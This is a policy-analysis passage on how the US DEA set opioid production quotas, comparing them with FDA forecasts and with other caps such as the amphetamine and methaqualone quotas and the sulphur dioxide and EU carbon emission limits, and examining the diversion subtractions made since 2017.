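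When DEA asked for comments on the initial 2012 quotas, 11 manufacturers and only five other people responded, according to DEA (2011). One letter came from a mother whose only child had died of an overdose of prescription pills. Another came from the president of Advocates for the Reform of Prescription Opioids, whose 18-year-old daughter had died after taking OxyContin. He argued that rising quotas and rising deaths were closely linked, and called the proposed oxycodone quota "unconscionable". DEA replied that prescription drug abuse called for education, treatment and enforcement, and left the oxycodone quota as proposed.

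### FDA's forecasts and DEA's quotas

DEA also had FDA's yearly forecasts of demand, which FDA later compared with actual purchases. The table gives FDA's figures beside DEA's final quotas, all in kilograms.

| Year | Oxycodone: FDA forecast | DEA quota | Actual demand | Hydrocodone: FDA forecast | DEA quota | Actual demand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 64,346 | 105,500 | 67,083 | 61,165 | 55,000 | 58,584 |
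| 2011 | 75,516 | 98,000 | 69,651 | 62,539 | 59,000 | 62,341 |
| 2012 | 74,614 | 105,200 | 66,728 | 64,218 | 79,700 | 62,448 |
| 2013 | 66,731 | 153,750 | 59,337 | 63,497 | 99,625 | 60,585 |
| 2014 | 59,337 | 149,375 | 58,115 | 59,709 | 99,625 | 55,648 |
| 2015 | 57,071 | 141,375 | 58,703 | 51,886 | 99,625 | 48,488 |

The oxycodone quota was above FDA's forecast every year, by 30 percent in 2011 and by about 150 percent in 2014 and 2015. The 2014 forecast is probably a copying error, because it matches actual demand in 2013 to the last decimal place. The 2015 quota was 247 percent of the forecast, or just under 150 percent above it, but the West Virginia Attorney General's Office wrote that DEA had exceeded the forecast "by as much as 247%". The hydrocodone quota was 57 percent above FDA's forecast in 2013 and came close to double only in 2015, though the office wrote that it was nearly double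 by 2013.

FDA forecast only US sales, while DEA's quotas also had to cover exports, stocks and, from 2013, the emergency reserve. DEA described the reserve as 25 percent of domestic needs, but the 2013 hydrocodone figure suggests that DEA multiplied the entire quota by 1.25. Removing a reserve of that size from the 2013 oxycodone quota leaves 123,000 kilograms, still 84 percent above FDA's forecast. Exports and extra stocks would have to account for the difference of about 56,000 kilograms, nearly as much as the whole country bought that year. The investigation gives no export totals, so some of this gap may have been justified, but it is hard to see how most of it could have been.

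Hydrocodone's quota, by contrast, was lower than both FDA's forecast and actual demand in 2010 and 2011, and companies presumably made up the difference from stocks. Some of the 2012 increase may therefore have been a reasonable correction. After that, demand fell by 22 percent in three years while the quota rose by 25 percent.

FDA's forecasts for the two drugs missed actual demand by less than 6 percent on average, and 10 of the 12 were too high. FDA did not subtract diversion from the forecasts, so they did not measure medical need. Margaret Hamburg, then the head of FDA, wrote to DEA about the differences between the forecasts and the quotas and asked how DEA set the quotas. The investigators found no reply in the files.

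### How DEA treated diversion

The March 2019 request was meant to find DEA's method for subtracting diverted drugs. The West Virginia office found no formula, estimate or written procedure for doing so. The closest it found was a set of memos about individual companies that had applied for quotas.

Before approving an application, the quota staff asked colleagues in DEA's regulatory section whether they had adverse information about the company or its customers. They often did, and some customers were under investigation, but the usual advice was to go ahead. In a memo from the winter of 2009–2010, DEA staff reported that they did not have "sufficient grounds to limit, restrict, or deny" the requests and recommended completing 197 applications.

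In 2011 and 2012 the regulatory section sometimes recommended a smaller quota, or none, usually because a customer had retired or had lost permission to handle controlled drugs. A few recommended cuts involved customers still under investigation. The investigators found no sign that these cases lowered a national quota. They also found that the most a company stood to lose was part of the increase it had requested. This last finding is less certain because the memos are too heavily redacted to tell which ones concerned opioids.

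DEA knew that diversion was a large problem. In August 2012 a staff member sent Joseph Rannazzisi, then head of its diversion division, a study which found that over 75 percent of people who abused prescription opioids used drugs prescribed to someone else. In asking Congress to fund its diversion squads, DEA reported that oxycodone cases at state and local forensic laboratories had risen by 330 percent from 2001 to 2009, and hydrocodone cases by 314 percent. DEA could not work out from these figures how many kilograms people had diverted, but they were evidence that part of the growth in sales was not medical. DEA used them to justify its budget but, as far as the released files show, never to set a quota.

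### The unequal penalties for error

When a quota is too low, pharmacies run out within months, patients and doctors complain, and manufacturers can point to DEA as the agency that refused them more. The harm from too high a quota appears later and elsewhere, and is hard to trace to the quota. By the time someone dies of an overdose, a distributor, a doctor, a pharmacist and perhaps a dealer have also played a part, and the death certificate doesn't record which year's quota allowed the drug to be made.

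A small calculation shows how this difference could push a quota upward. Suppose officials think that the country needs between 50 and 70 tonnes of a drug, with every amount in that range equally likely. If they expect as much blame for each tonne of excess as for each tonne of shortage, their safest choice is 60 tonnes. If a tonne of shortage brings nine times as much blame, they should choose a quota with a 90 percent chance of being enough, which is 68 tonnes. In general, the best chance of having enough is

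**blame for shortage ÷ (blame for shortage + blame for excess)**

If no one blames officials for setting a quota too high, a quota of 70 tonnes is no safer for them than one of 150 tonnes, so they have no reason to refuse companies that ask for more.

This fits the opioid figures fairly well. The worst underestimate in FDA's forecasts for oxycodone and hydrocodone was about 4 percent, so ordinary caution about forecasting errors would have led to a small margin, not a quota twice as large as sales. DEA had no obvious financial motive either. Registration fees pay for its quota staff, but the law sets those fees to recover the program's cost, so a larger quota did not bring in more money.

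During a very public shortage in 2011 and 2012, patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) struggled to find medicines made from the stimulant amphetamine. Some parents called more than 30 pharmacies. In a survey by a group for people with ADHD, 18 percent of respondents said they had to change medication during a shortage. In January 2012, *ADHD Drugs Remain in Short Supply* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that critics were blaming DEA's quota.

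DEA responded by raising the amphetamine limit by 6,700 kilograms in 2011, and in July 2012 it proposed another increase, the largest in a set of changes that also covered painkillers, according to RAPS (2012), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals. Under pressure from patients and legislators, DEA eventually raised the quota for amphetamine made for sale from 25,300 kilograms to as much as 49,000 kilograms in 2014, according to *Government Report Slams DEA for Oversight of Drug Production Quota System* (Gaffney, 2015). If the emergency reserve made up a fifth of the 2014 figure, as it apparently did for the opioids, the rest of the quota still grew by 55 percent.

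DEA did not believe its quota had caused the shortage. In a letter that GAO printed with its 2015 audit, Rannazzisi wrote that manufacturers had applied for only a very small part of the 2011 increase. Companies had destroyed a significant number of amphetamine doses that year, and millions of doses of ADHD medicines were still with distributors and pharmacies in December. GAO could not test this account, because it found DEA's shipment and quota data too unreliable.

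DEA usually held back some of the amphetamine quota until later in the year. For 2012 it released more at the start, to see whether manufacturers would still claim to have a shortage. It did not monitor the result, and its officials could not tell GAO whether the change made a difference.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Sheldon Whitehouse had asked for the audit in response to complaints about shortages. GAO counted 168 shortages of controlled drugs between January 2001 and June 2013, nearly 70 percent of which began after 2007. GAO also criticized DEA for missing its deadlines and for errors in its quota records. An estimated 44 percent of the 2011 records contained at least one wrong entry, compared with 10 percent in 2012.

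The evidence that quotas had caused shortages was much weaker. FDA's data for January 2010 to June 2013 listed 40 shortages of Schedule II drugs, and manufacturers blamed quotas for seven of them. GAO could not establish a causal link. About 43 percent of the controlled-drug shortages since 2001 involved drugs in schedules that have no quotas, and shortages of ordinary medicines had risen in the same years. Late quotas could still have made some shortages worse. Manufacturers said DEA usually set their quotas in late December, too late to order ingredients for January, so they began the year with only what they had in stock.

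DEA and FDA disagreed about what counted as a shortage. If hospitals ran out of 1-milliliter vials of hydromorphone but could buy 5-milliliter vials, DEA saw no shortage. FDA considered whether doctors could safely substitute one product for the other. DEA also suspected companies of reporting false shortages to FDA to obtain more quota.

GAO made seven recommendations about DEA's records, procedures and cooperation with FDA. It noted that prescription painkillers had killed almost 17,000 Americans in 2011, but it did not recommend that DEA check whether its quotas were too high, partly because the senators had asked about shortages. Congress had shown the same priorities in a 2012 law, which gave DEA 30 days to answer a manufacturer's request for more quota if the drug was in short supply but required nothing similar when a quota was too large.

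### Secrecy and the companies' defense

DEA publishes the national quota for each drug but not each company's share. Outsiders could see that the oxycodone quota rose by 46 percent in 2013, but not which manufacturers had asked for more or how much each received. In response to a 2017 request from West Virginia, DEA declined to search for letters about individual companies' quotas, saying there were too many. GAO waited from January 2013 to March 2014 for quota data and got it only after senior Justice Department officials intervened.

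DEA and the drug companies sometimes defended this secrecy together, as when both opposed releasing DEA's data on opioid sales to news organizations and others. A federal appeals court ruled in June 2019 that the lower court had been wrong to block the release. The judges noted that an earlier release of such data had caused "no demonstrated commercial harm", according to the WVU College of Law's *Fighting the opioid epidemic in the courtroom*. DEA still keeps some comments on quotas private. In 2024 it withheld three of 20, citing confidential business or personal information.

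States, cities and counties later sued drug companies over the epidemic, and the companies pointed out in their defense that DEA had approved the volumes. A 2019 review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General helped this argument by criticizing DEA. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, which represents drug distributors, responded that DEA's leaders had "consistently raised production quotas for opioids", according to a Washington Post article in the Sun Journal. The trial exhibits in San Francisco's case against Purdue and other companies included a copy of the review with a document stamp from Teva, another drug maker.

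The defense is accurate in that no company could lawfully make oxycodone without a quota. But it is circular as evidence that the volumes were medically justified, because companies gave DEA their sales as evidence of need, DEA raised the limit, and companies then cited the limit as evidence that the sales were proper. A quota also did not permit anyone to fill a suspicious order. Distributors do not receive quotas, and a separate rule required them to report orders of unusual size.

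### DEA's reply

DEA's defenders point out that the law requires the agency to provide for medical need as well as guard against abuse. A cancer patient has the same right to pain relief when others are misusing the drug. Doctors, not DEA, decide what to prescribe, and as Rannazzisi argued, cutting the quota would also hurt legitimate patients unless prescribing changed.

Retired officials made this case in the Sun Journal article. Ruth Carter, a former senior official in the diversion division, said that "prescriptions drive the quota" and thought it "totally wrong" that DEA could have controlled the epidemic through quotas. John Partridge, who had helped to supervise the division, knew of no national database of fraudulent prescriptions and did not see how anyone could measure diversion. On this view, Congress created the quotas to secure an adequate supply without a surplus, not to stop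 diversion.

These officials thought DEA had better tools. It shut down illegal internet pharmacies and Florida pill mills, and over a decade it brought about two dozen civil cases against manufacturers and distributors, with fines of nearly $500 million. In 2016 Congress weakened this kind of enforcement by narrowing DEA's power to suspend a company's registration immediately. Carter and Rannazzisi were by then working for lawyers or plaintiffs suing the drug industry, who had their own reasons to keep the blame on the companies. Their argument may still be right, but they were no more neutral than West Virginia's investigators.

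The duty to supply patients could justify a quota somewhat above FDA's forecast, but it does not explain the 2014 oxycodone quota, which was about twice actual demand even excluding the emergency reserve.

Carter's claim that prescriptions drive the quota is also wrong for the years after 2011. Demand for oxycodone fell by 16 percent between 2011 and 2015, but the quota rose by 44 percent. The same figures do support a narrower defense, that doctors and patients did not use more oxycodone just because DEA permitted more, and that much of the increase in the quota after 2012 probably never became pills.

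The claim that Congress never meant quotas to reduce diversion is the weakest part of the reply, because DEA's leaders had said the opposite. Michele Leonhart, then head of DEA, told Congress in 2011 that the quota system "serves the vital purpose of reducing the risk of diversion". A former official told the newspaper that Leonhart was referring only to thefts and seizures, but the released files contain no calculation that subtracted even those. Rannazzisi himself referred to DEA's "mandate to limit the supply of controlled substances available for diversion" in the letter to GAO.

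Partridge was right that no one had a reliable count of diverted pills, but DEA did not need one to turn down an increase. In 2002 it had held back Purdue's oxycodone because of OxyContin abuse, without knowing how many kilograms people were diverting.

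## Caps that did restrict supply: amphetamine, methaqualone and sulphur dioxide

In 1972 the US government limited amphetamine production to less than a fifth of the previous year's output. It used the same law and the same kind of quota that later let opioid production rise with sales. The amphetamine quota, the one on the sedative methaqualone and two limits on air pollution help to test whether a cap restrains supply when it is based on something other than the companies' sales.

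### Amphetamine in the early 1970s

By 1970 nearly seven million Americans, about one adult in twenty, were taking amphetamine on prescription, often to lose weight. *The Downer About Uppers*, in The New Atlantis, cites the historian Nicolas Rasmussen's estimate that illicit users brought the total to about ten million. The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, DEA's predecessor, estimated that 90 percent of the stimulants and sedatives on the illicit market came from licensed companies, doctors and pharmacies.

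The Controlled Substances Act first put amphetamine in Schedule III, which has no production quotas. The bureau moved it to Schedule II in July 1971 and then set a quota for 1972. GAO's *Efforts To Prevent Dangerous Drugs From Illicitly Reaching The Public* gives the figures for amphetamine and methamphetamine together. Companies made 14,282 kilograms in 1971 and asked to make 28,897 kilograms in 1972. The bureau allowed 2,533 kilograms, 82 percent less than the 1971 output and 91 percent less than the requests.

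The size of the requests shows that a regulator achieves little by trimming what companies ask for. Even if the bureau had halved every request, the quota would still have been slightly above the previous year's production.

The bureau most likely based its 1972 figure on a judgment about medical use. The figure can't have come from sales or company forecasts, since both pointed to a far higher one. The bureau's quota rules, dating from April 1971, listed changes in the "currently accepted medical use" of a drug as a relevant factor, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Part 1303*.

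FDA set out its own view of amphetamine's medical uses mostly after the first quota cut. In February 1973 it accepted the drug as a diet aid for a few weeks at a time, and warned that it would take further action if abuse continued. It also began withdrawing approval of pills that combined amphetamine with other drugs. Time's *Medicine* (1973) reported that by April the government had proposed an even lower quota for that year and was recalling most diet drugs that contained amphetamine. In 1974 FDA accepted amphetamine for hyperactive children and for narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep.

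In a notice in the Federal Register (1979), FDA repeated its earlier finding that amphetamine abuse fell mainly between 1970 and 1973 "as a result of regulatory actions" and changed little afterward. The quota was only one of those actions. Schedule II drugs also require a new prescription for each fill, and companies must store them more securely.

Doctors had started prescribing less amphetamine before the quota existed. *Evaluating Drug Control Effectiveness* (Gropper 1975), a study for the DEA, found that prescriptions for stimulants fell by about 12 percent a year from 1969 and leveled off around 1973. Prescriptions for amphetamines fell while those for other stimulants rose, so some patients probably switched. The quota was much lower than the companies wanted, but it didn't cause the whole decline.

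Some of the remaining supply went to patients without a good reason to take it. At a 1977 public hearing, DEA's head, Peter Bensinger, said that one doctor in New England had dispensed about 2 percent of the national methamphetamine quota, or roughly a million doses. Wisconsin officials looked at 73 doctors whose patients used the ten pharmacies that bought the most of one amphetamine brand, and found that eight of the doctors had written 83 percent of the prescriptions. Joseph Rannazzisi's later objection to cutting opioid quotas applies here too, because a national limit does not control which patients get the drug.

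By then FDA was considering whether to end the use of amphetamine for weight loss. Of the 55 people who gave a view, 30 were in favor and 25 against. Philip Tannenbaum, medical director of the manufacturer Smith, Kline and French, argued that FDA had overstated how often legal amphetamine led to abuse. FDA divided abuse reports by pharmacy prescriptions, and Tannenbaum pointed out that this left out pills that doctors supplied directly. He also calculated that reports had fallen by 27 percent between 1974 and 1976. FDA rechecked its figures and found a significant decline in cases involving amphetamine and other drugs, but not in cases involving amphetamine alone. In July 1979 it announced its decision to remove weight loss from the approved uses and offered the companies a chance to request a hearing.

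Canada had taken that step in November 1971, when it restricted amphetamine to a short list of conditions, including narcolepsy and hyperactivity in children. Doctors needed permission to prescribe it for anything else, and officials received only 36 such requests in a year from the country's 38,000 doctors. Canada made no amphetamine of its own, and its imports fell from 757 kilograms in 1971 to 0.71 kilograms in 1977, enough for about 140,000 5-milligram tablets. Limiting which patients could get the drug reduced supply further than the US quota had, without any national limit on the weight supplied.

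### Methaqualone, 1973 to 1984

Methaqualone, a sleeping pill best known by the brand name Quaalude, went on sale in the United States in 1965. It entered Schedule II on October 4, 1973. DEA began to lower the production quota that year and cut it to zero in 1981, according to KQED's *Lawmakers Put Pressure on the DEA to Limit Supply of Prescription Drugs*. The last US manufacturer stopped making the drug around the same time.

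Accounts differ on when methaqualone became illegal. *Quaalude*, an article on the drug history blog Points, dates the act of Congress that moved it to Schedule I to 1983. DEA's *Drugs of Abuse* dates both that move and the end of marketing to 1984. DEA's date is probably right. Sales could have continued after domestic production ended if companies were using up stocks or buying powder from abroad.

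Gropper compared abuse reports from the ten months before methaqualone entered Schedule II with those from the ten months after, using data from a national network of emergency rooms, crisis centers, hospitals and medical examiners. The table gives reports, adjusted for the number of facilities, for methaqualone and for three barbiturates, another class of sedative, that DEA moved from Schedule III to Schedule II that November. The last column shows how reports changed over the same months for drugs whose legal status stayed the same.

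| Drug | Abuse rate before | Abuse rate after | Change | Change for other drugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Methaqualone | 60.7 | 32.6 | −46% | −1% |
| Secobarbital | 49.7 | 41.8 | −16% | −9% |
| Pentobarbital | 17.7 | 12.5 | −30% | −9% |
| Amobarbital | 2.8 | 2.4 | −14% | −9% |

Methaqualone abuse also moved closely with legal prescriptions from month to month. Gropper fitted a line to 15 months of data:

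**monthly abuse reports = 1.35 × prescriptions (in thousands) + 56**

The line predicts about 461 reports at 300,000 prescriptions a month and about 259 at 150,000. The correlation was much weaker for the barbiturates, perhaps because more of their users bought from illicit sellers who had built up supplies over many years. Prescriptions and reports for methaqualone both fell over the period, so the correlation does not prove that fewer prescriptions caused the decline in abuse. Gropper also worked for the agency whose policy he was evaluating, and his study measured the whole effect of moving to Schedule II, not the quota's share of it. Patients do not seem to have suffered much, since DEA's files contained only three complaints or inquiries about access to any of the nine sedatives and stimulants in the study.

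The early gains did not last. By 1981, the year the quota reached zero, DEA ranked methaqualone second only to marijuana in illicit use, according to PBS. The agency estimated that people had bought 20 million pills on the street in 1980 and expected the number to double within a year. Much of the methaqualone powder came from factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China, which US quotas did not cover. Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, persuaded those countries to stop the trade, and by 1984 the drug had almost disappeared from the US market.

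Amphetamine is a stronger example than methaqualone of a quota that restricted supply. Companies asked for 11 times the amphetamine quota they received, so there is little doubt that the cap stopped production they had planned. Methaqualone prescriptions and manufacturers' interest were collapsing while DEA lowered the quota, so a quota that simply followed sales would have fallen too. The amphetamine figures contradict KQED's description of methaqualone as the "lone historical exception", the only case in which quotas constrained a drug comparable to opioids.

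### Why opioids were a harder case

Doctors could replace amphetamine and methaqualone fairly easily. The FDA concluded that amphetamine had no advantage over other appetite suppressants, and there were plenty of other sleeping pills. Opioids have no equally good replacement for many people with severe pain, and no medical group thinks doctors should stop using them. An 82 percent cut in oxycodone production would have left cancer and surgery patients without pain treatment.

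It was also easier to say who needed amphetamine. If a government decides that a drug should be used for narcolepsy and childhood hyperactivity but not for long-term dieting, it can estimate how many people have those conditions and how much they take. Opioids are prescribed for pain from causes as different as broken bones, cancer and backache, and doctors disagreed about how many people with long-term pain should take them. DEA had no comparable medical decision from which to calculate a quota.

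Regulators also acted sooner than they did with opioids. Methaqualone had been on the US market for eight years when it entered Schedule II. OxyContin was in Schedule II from its launch in 1996, but DEA first made a large cut to the oxycodone quota 21 years later. By then many patients depended on opioids, and several companies had built large businesses on them. Amphetamine is a partial exception, because companies had sold it since the 1930s and millions of people were taking it when the bureau cut production.

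### Two caps on emissions

Pollution caps are a simpler comparison because they don't involve medical need. Companies receive or buy permits, each allowing them to emit one ton of a gas, and can trade them with one another. Unlike drug quotas, these permits have a price that shows whether the cap is restricting emissions. If permits cost almost nothing, companies have more than they need, so it isn't.

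Congress wrote the national limit on sulphur dioxide into the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Coal-burning power plants emit the gas, which causes acid rain, and they released about 17 million tons of it in 1980. The law set looser limits at first, then a permanent limit of about 8.95 million tons a year from 2010.

Most plants received permits according to a formula:

**yearly permits = average yearly fuel use in 1985–1987 × standard emission rate ÷ 2,000**

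The law measured fuel use by heat content, in millions of British thermal units. The standard rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million units in the first phase, which began in 1995 and covered mostly large, dirty plants. It fell to 1.2 pounds in 2000, when the second phase began. A plant that had burned 50 million such units a year would get 62,500 permits a year at first and 30,000 later. Its owner could not get more by predicting growth, because permits were based on fuel use in years before the law passed. Utilities lobbied for extra permits and some got them, but the national total was fixed in the second phase, so most of the extra permits came out of other companies' shares.

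In 1995 plants in the program received permits for about 8.7 million tons and emitted about 5.3 million. The cap still gave companies a reason to cut emissions early, because they could save unused permits for the stricter second phase. For the same reason, permits still had a price, roughly $70 to $200 a ton in the later 1990s. By 2010 the country's power plants emitted about 5 million tons a year.

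The cap was not the only reason emissions fell. Deregulation of the railroads in 1980 had made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power plants in the Midwest, and some plants would have switched to it without the cap. Later pollution rules forced further cuts, and by 2012 permits sold for less than a dollar because the national cap no longer restricted emissions. Since the cap was fixed by law, it would not rise because companies wanted to emit more, but regulators also could not lower it without Congress when companies could easily emit less.

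The European Union set its first cap on carbon dioxide in almost the opposite way. The first phase of its carbon market ran from January 1, 2005 to December 31, 2007, according to the National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009). Each government wrote a plan for its own industries, and the plans together determined the EU's total. Few governments had reliable measurements for individual factories, so they relied heavily on companies' own records and forecasts. The European Commission reviewed the plans and reduced the totals in some of them.

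Even then the total was too high. Ellerman and Buchner, in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3 percent lower than the permits companies had received. Companies received roughly 2.1 billion permits a year, so the surplus was about 60 million tonnes annually. Companies overstating their future emissions by 6 percent and governments trimming the requests by 3 percent would produce a surplus of about that size.

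Traders discovered the surplus when governments published the first measured emissions in the spring of 2006. IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reported that permits fell from €30 a tonne on April 24 to €11.50 on May 2. By the end of the first phase, permits were almost worthless.

Companies could not carry their permits into 2008, so even a small surplus could push the price toward zero. The energy research group Agora Energiewende also attributes the price collapse to an oversupply of permits.

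The cap may have had some effect despite the 3 percent surplus. Companies paid substantial prices for permits in 2005 and early 2006, and some probably cut their emissions as a result, which would have added to the surplus. Ellerman and Buchner used data on economic activity to try to separate these cuts from the effect of plans that issued too many permits. But once companies had more permits than they needed, the cap no longer restricted their emissions.

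The Commission learned from the mistake. One of its officials, Peter Zapfel, said the first year of measurements gave it "a much better fact-based platform", and it cut the allowances in many of the national plans for the second phase. Allowance prices in that phase also ended up low after the financial crisis reduced industrial output.

### How far the cases support the explanation

The amphetamine and sulphur dioxide caps restricted companies for years, and companies couldn't raise either total by selling more or predicting growth. The opioid quotas and the first EU cap depended much more on what companies sold or expected to emit, and both ended up too high. A cap therefore seems more likely to restrict companies when it isn't based on their expected sales. Regulators can still use company data to divide the total, as the sulphur dioxide formula did, as long as new sales don't increase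 the total.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule. Weak opposition could also explain much of the pattern, and methaqualone fits either explanation. Governments may set strict caps only when they are easy to meet. Doctors could prescribe other diet drugs instead of amphetamine, and power companies could buy low-sulphur coal. In Europe, each government had a reason to be generous to its own industries regardless of the forecasts, because strict limits might have sent business to a neighboring country.

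The strict amphetamine cap also did not last. Nothing in the law required DEA to keep following the judgment behind the 1972 number. When several companies told DEA that the proposed 1996 amphetamine quota was too small, they cited their 1995 sales and their forecasts for the following year. By 2005 the quota for amphetamine made for sale was 14,500 kilograms, according to the *Aggregate Production Quota History for Selected Substances*. That was slightly more than the combined amount of amphetamine and methamphetamine that companies had produced in 1971, and by 2014 the quota had more than tripled from its 2005 level. Much of the growth came from treating ADHD, a use that FDA had accepted in the 1970s, so the higher quota may have met a real need. But DEA was once again estimating that need largely from sales.

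## The cuts since 2017 and the attempt to subtract diversion

Chuck Rosenberg, DEA's acting head, made the first large cut to the oxycodone quota, for 2017, under the existing regulations. As the West Virginia Attorney General's office pointed out, those regulations had since 1971 allowed but not required DEA to weigh "other factors" it thought relevant.

In 2018 a new regulation and then an act of Congress required DEA to take diversion into account. It has since subtracted very little, less than 0.1 percent of the oxycodone quota for 2020 and about 0.7 percent for 2026, so most of the fall in the quota has other causes.

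### The 2017 cut

The oxycodone quota fell by 37,650 kilograms, from 139,150 in 2016 to 101,500 in 2017. Most of the drop came from ending the 25 percent buffer. If the buffer applied to the whole 2016 quota, removing it would have lowered the quota to 111,320 kilograms (139,150 ÷ 1.25). That reduction of 27,830 kilograms is about three-quarters of the drop. The true share was probably a little lower, because DEA described the buffer as a percentage of domestic needs only.

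DEA's original proposal for 2017 came even closer to simply removing the buffer. The proposed quota of 108,510 kilograms was only 2.5 percent below the 2016 quota minus the buffer.

The cut therefore mostly withdrew permission to make oxycodone that companies weren't making. Even after the cut, the quota was 73 percent above the 58,703 kilograms the country bought in 2015.

When DEA announced the cut in October 2016, it cited a survey in which 6.5 million Americans over the age of 12 had used controlled prescription medicines non-medically in the past month, but it did not describe subtracting anything from the quotas to account for that misuse. DEA also wrote in the announcement that Congress had intended the quota system to "reduce or eliminate diversion". Some of its retired officials later denied that Congress had intended this.

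Anson, who writes for a news site for pain patients, attributes the start of the cuts to pressure from Congress and anti-opioid activists. In 2017, Senator Dick Durbin and other senators publicly urged DEA to lower the quotas, but this was after the first large cut, so their appeal could only have influenced later ones. In March 2018, President Trump announced a plan to cut opioid prescriptions filled nationwide by a third within three years.

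### The lawsuit, the 2018 rule and the SUPPORT Act

On December 8, 2017, West Virginia challenged the 2018 quotas in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (*West Virginia v. DEA*). The state thought DEA was still counting diverted drugs as medical need, and wanted it to adjust its sales figures for the rate at which opioids were diverted from medical use.

DEA proposed a new rule in April 2018, four months after West Virginia sued. It published the final version in July, and the rule took effect on August 15. The state then dropped the case, so the court never decided whether the old method of setting quotas was lawful.

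The rule added two factors to the five that DEA already had to consider: the extent of diversion, and relevant information from the states and from federal health agencies, including FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. States can also object that a proposed quota is excessive, and in some circumstances DEA must hold a hearing if a state asks for one.

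Congress went further in October 2018 with the SUPPORT Act, a law on opioid addiction. Section 3282 requires DEA to estimate how much of a drug people divert in the United States whenever it sets a quota for fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone or hydromorphone. In making the estimate, DEA must consider reliable information on overdose deaths, abuse and the drug's overall effect on public health. It must then make "appropriate quota reductions" from the quota it would otherwise have set.

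The rule covers every drug with a quota but only requires DEA to consider diversion. The Act requires DEA to make a reduction, but only for the five opioids, not for morphine, codeine or amphetamine. It also lets DEA decide how large a reduction is appropriate, so the agency can comply with a very small one.

DEA later proposed regulations to carry out the Act. The American Hospital Association and other groups asked it to consider drug shortages as well, because they feared that the cuts planned for 2020 would make injectable opioids harder to get. States, meanwhile, wanted DEA to subtract more from the quotas.

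### Thefts and seizures

The cuts continued while the rules were changing. *DOJ, DEA Seek 10% Reduction in Opioid Manufacturing* (Brennan, 2018) reported that the government wanted to cut production of six opioids by 10 percent for 2019. For 2020, DEA (2019) proposed to cut oxycodone by 9 percent, hydrocodone by 19, hydromorphone by 25, fentanyl by 31 and oxymorphone by 55. Combined allowable production of these five drugs and morphine would then be 53 percent lower than in 2016.

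To estimate diversion for the 2020 quotas, DEA used reports of stolen drugs and law enforcement seizures. It calculated how much of each of the five opioids the stolen and seized drugs contained and reduced the quotas "by the corresponding quantities". For oxycodone, the reduction was 57 kilograms out of a total of nearly 72,600 kilograms.

That level was 9 percent below the 2019 quota, a cut of about 7,200 kilograms. The subtraction for diversion made up less than 1 percent of the cut.

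DEA's estimate of diversion for the whole country, 57 kilograms, is enough for about 5.7 million tablets of 10 milligrams. In West Virginia alone, the number of oxycodone pills dispensed fell by about 19 million, from nearly 44 million in 2012 to under 25 million in 2018. Patients had no doubt needed many of those pills, but the drop was more than three times DEA's national estimate.

The estimate was so low because most diversion doesn't show up as missing stock. If a pharmacy fills a prescription from a corrupt doctor, its stock still matches its records, so it has no theft to report. The same is true when a patient collects prescriptions from four doctors, or goes home from surgery with 50 pills too many and gives them to a relative. Police later seize only some of these drugs.

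DEA knew this from its experience with OxyContin. It told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that people had diverted the drug through fraudulent prescriptions, over-prescribing and visits to several doctors, as well as through theft and illegal sales.

The West Virginia Attorney General's office cited research that 71 percent of the 5 million Americans who had recently abused opioids, or about 3.55 million people, got them through diversion. Many would have used other opioids, but even if only one in ten used oxycodone, DEA's figure of 57 kilograms would have given each of those users just 16 tablets of 10 milligrams a year. DEA counted only recorded losses, and the true amount was almost certainly much larger.

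In their October 2019 letter, West Virginia and six other states asked DEA to use the same method for every drug with a quota. DEA had noted that its theft and seizure databases held "usable information" on drugs not covered by the SUPPORT Act, but it had published no estimates for them. It proposed keeping the quota for amphetamine made for sale at its 2019 level.

The states also wanted DEA to consider over-prescribing in general. A doctor who prescribes too many tablets in good faith hasn't diverted anything, but the surplus doesn't meet a medical need. Even a perfect estimate of diversion would miss many of these tablets, because some patients take more than they need.

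### Red flags in prescription records

By the time it set the 2026 quotas, DEA was using prescription records too. States run databases called prescription drug monitoring programs, in which pharmacies record each controlled drug they dispense, with the names of the patient and the prescriber. DEA's proposal in the Federal Register (2025) explains how it turned these records into an estimate:

1. DEA asked states for data on patients whose prescriptions from 2022 to 2024 had any of three warning signs, or "red flags". The patient had received opioids from at least three prescribers within 90 days, had a daily dose equivalent to more than 240 milligrams of morphine, or had paid cash without claiming on insurance.
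2. It calculated these patients as a percentage of the population in the states that replied, then projected the percentage forward to 2026.
3. It forecast national sales of each drug for 2026, using data from IQVIA.
4. It multiplied the percentage by the forecast sales.
5. It added the amounts that companies and pharmacies had reported stolen or lost in 2024. It also added oxycodone that its investigators had found missing at a drug company in January 2025.

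The dose limit works out at 160 milligrams of oxycodone a day, or sixteen 10-milligram tablets. DEA set it this high to allow for cancer patients who need large doses.

The table gives the results in grams. The fifth column shows the total as a percentage of the 2026 quota before any subtraction, and the last column shows the cuts from 2025 that Anson reported.

| Drug | Red-flag estimate (g) | Theft and loss (g) | Total (g) | Total as share of quota | Cut from 2025 |
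|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oxycodone | 302,819 | 43,978 | 346,797 | 0.686% | 6.24% |
| Hydrocodone | 124,656 | 18,765 | 143,421 | 0.529% | 0.529% |
| Hydromorphone | 477 | 1,653 | 2,130 | 0.109% | 0.109% |
| Fentanyl | 27 | 78 | 105 | 0.014% | 0.014% |
| Oxymorphone | 0 | 97 | 97 | 0.021% | not given |

The oxycodone estimate is about six times the one for 2020, although the quota is 31 percent smaller.

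DEA described these totals as amounts "to be considered" and did not state that it had subtracted them in full. But for hydrocodone, hydromorphone and fentanyl, the cut from the 2025 quota matches the diversion estimate to the last published digit. DEA seems to have subtracted the full estimates from those quotas and changed nothing else.

For oxycodone, by contrast, estimated diversion accounts for only about a tenth of the cut in quota, which was about 3,340 kilograms. DEA's other reasons for the cut were falling medical use and a sharp drop in requests for oxycodone to develop new products.

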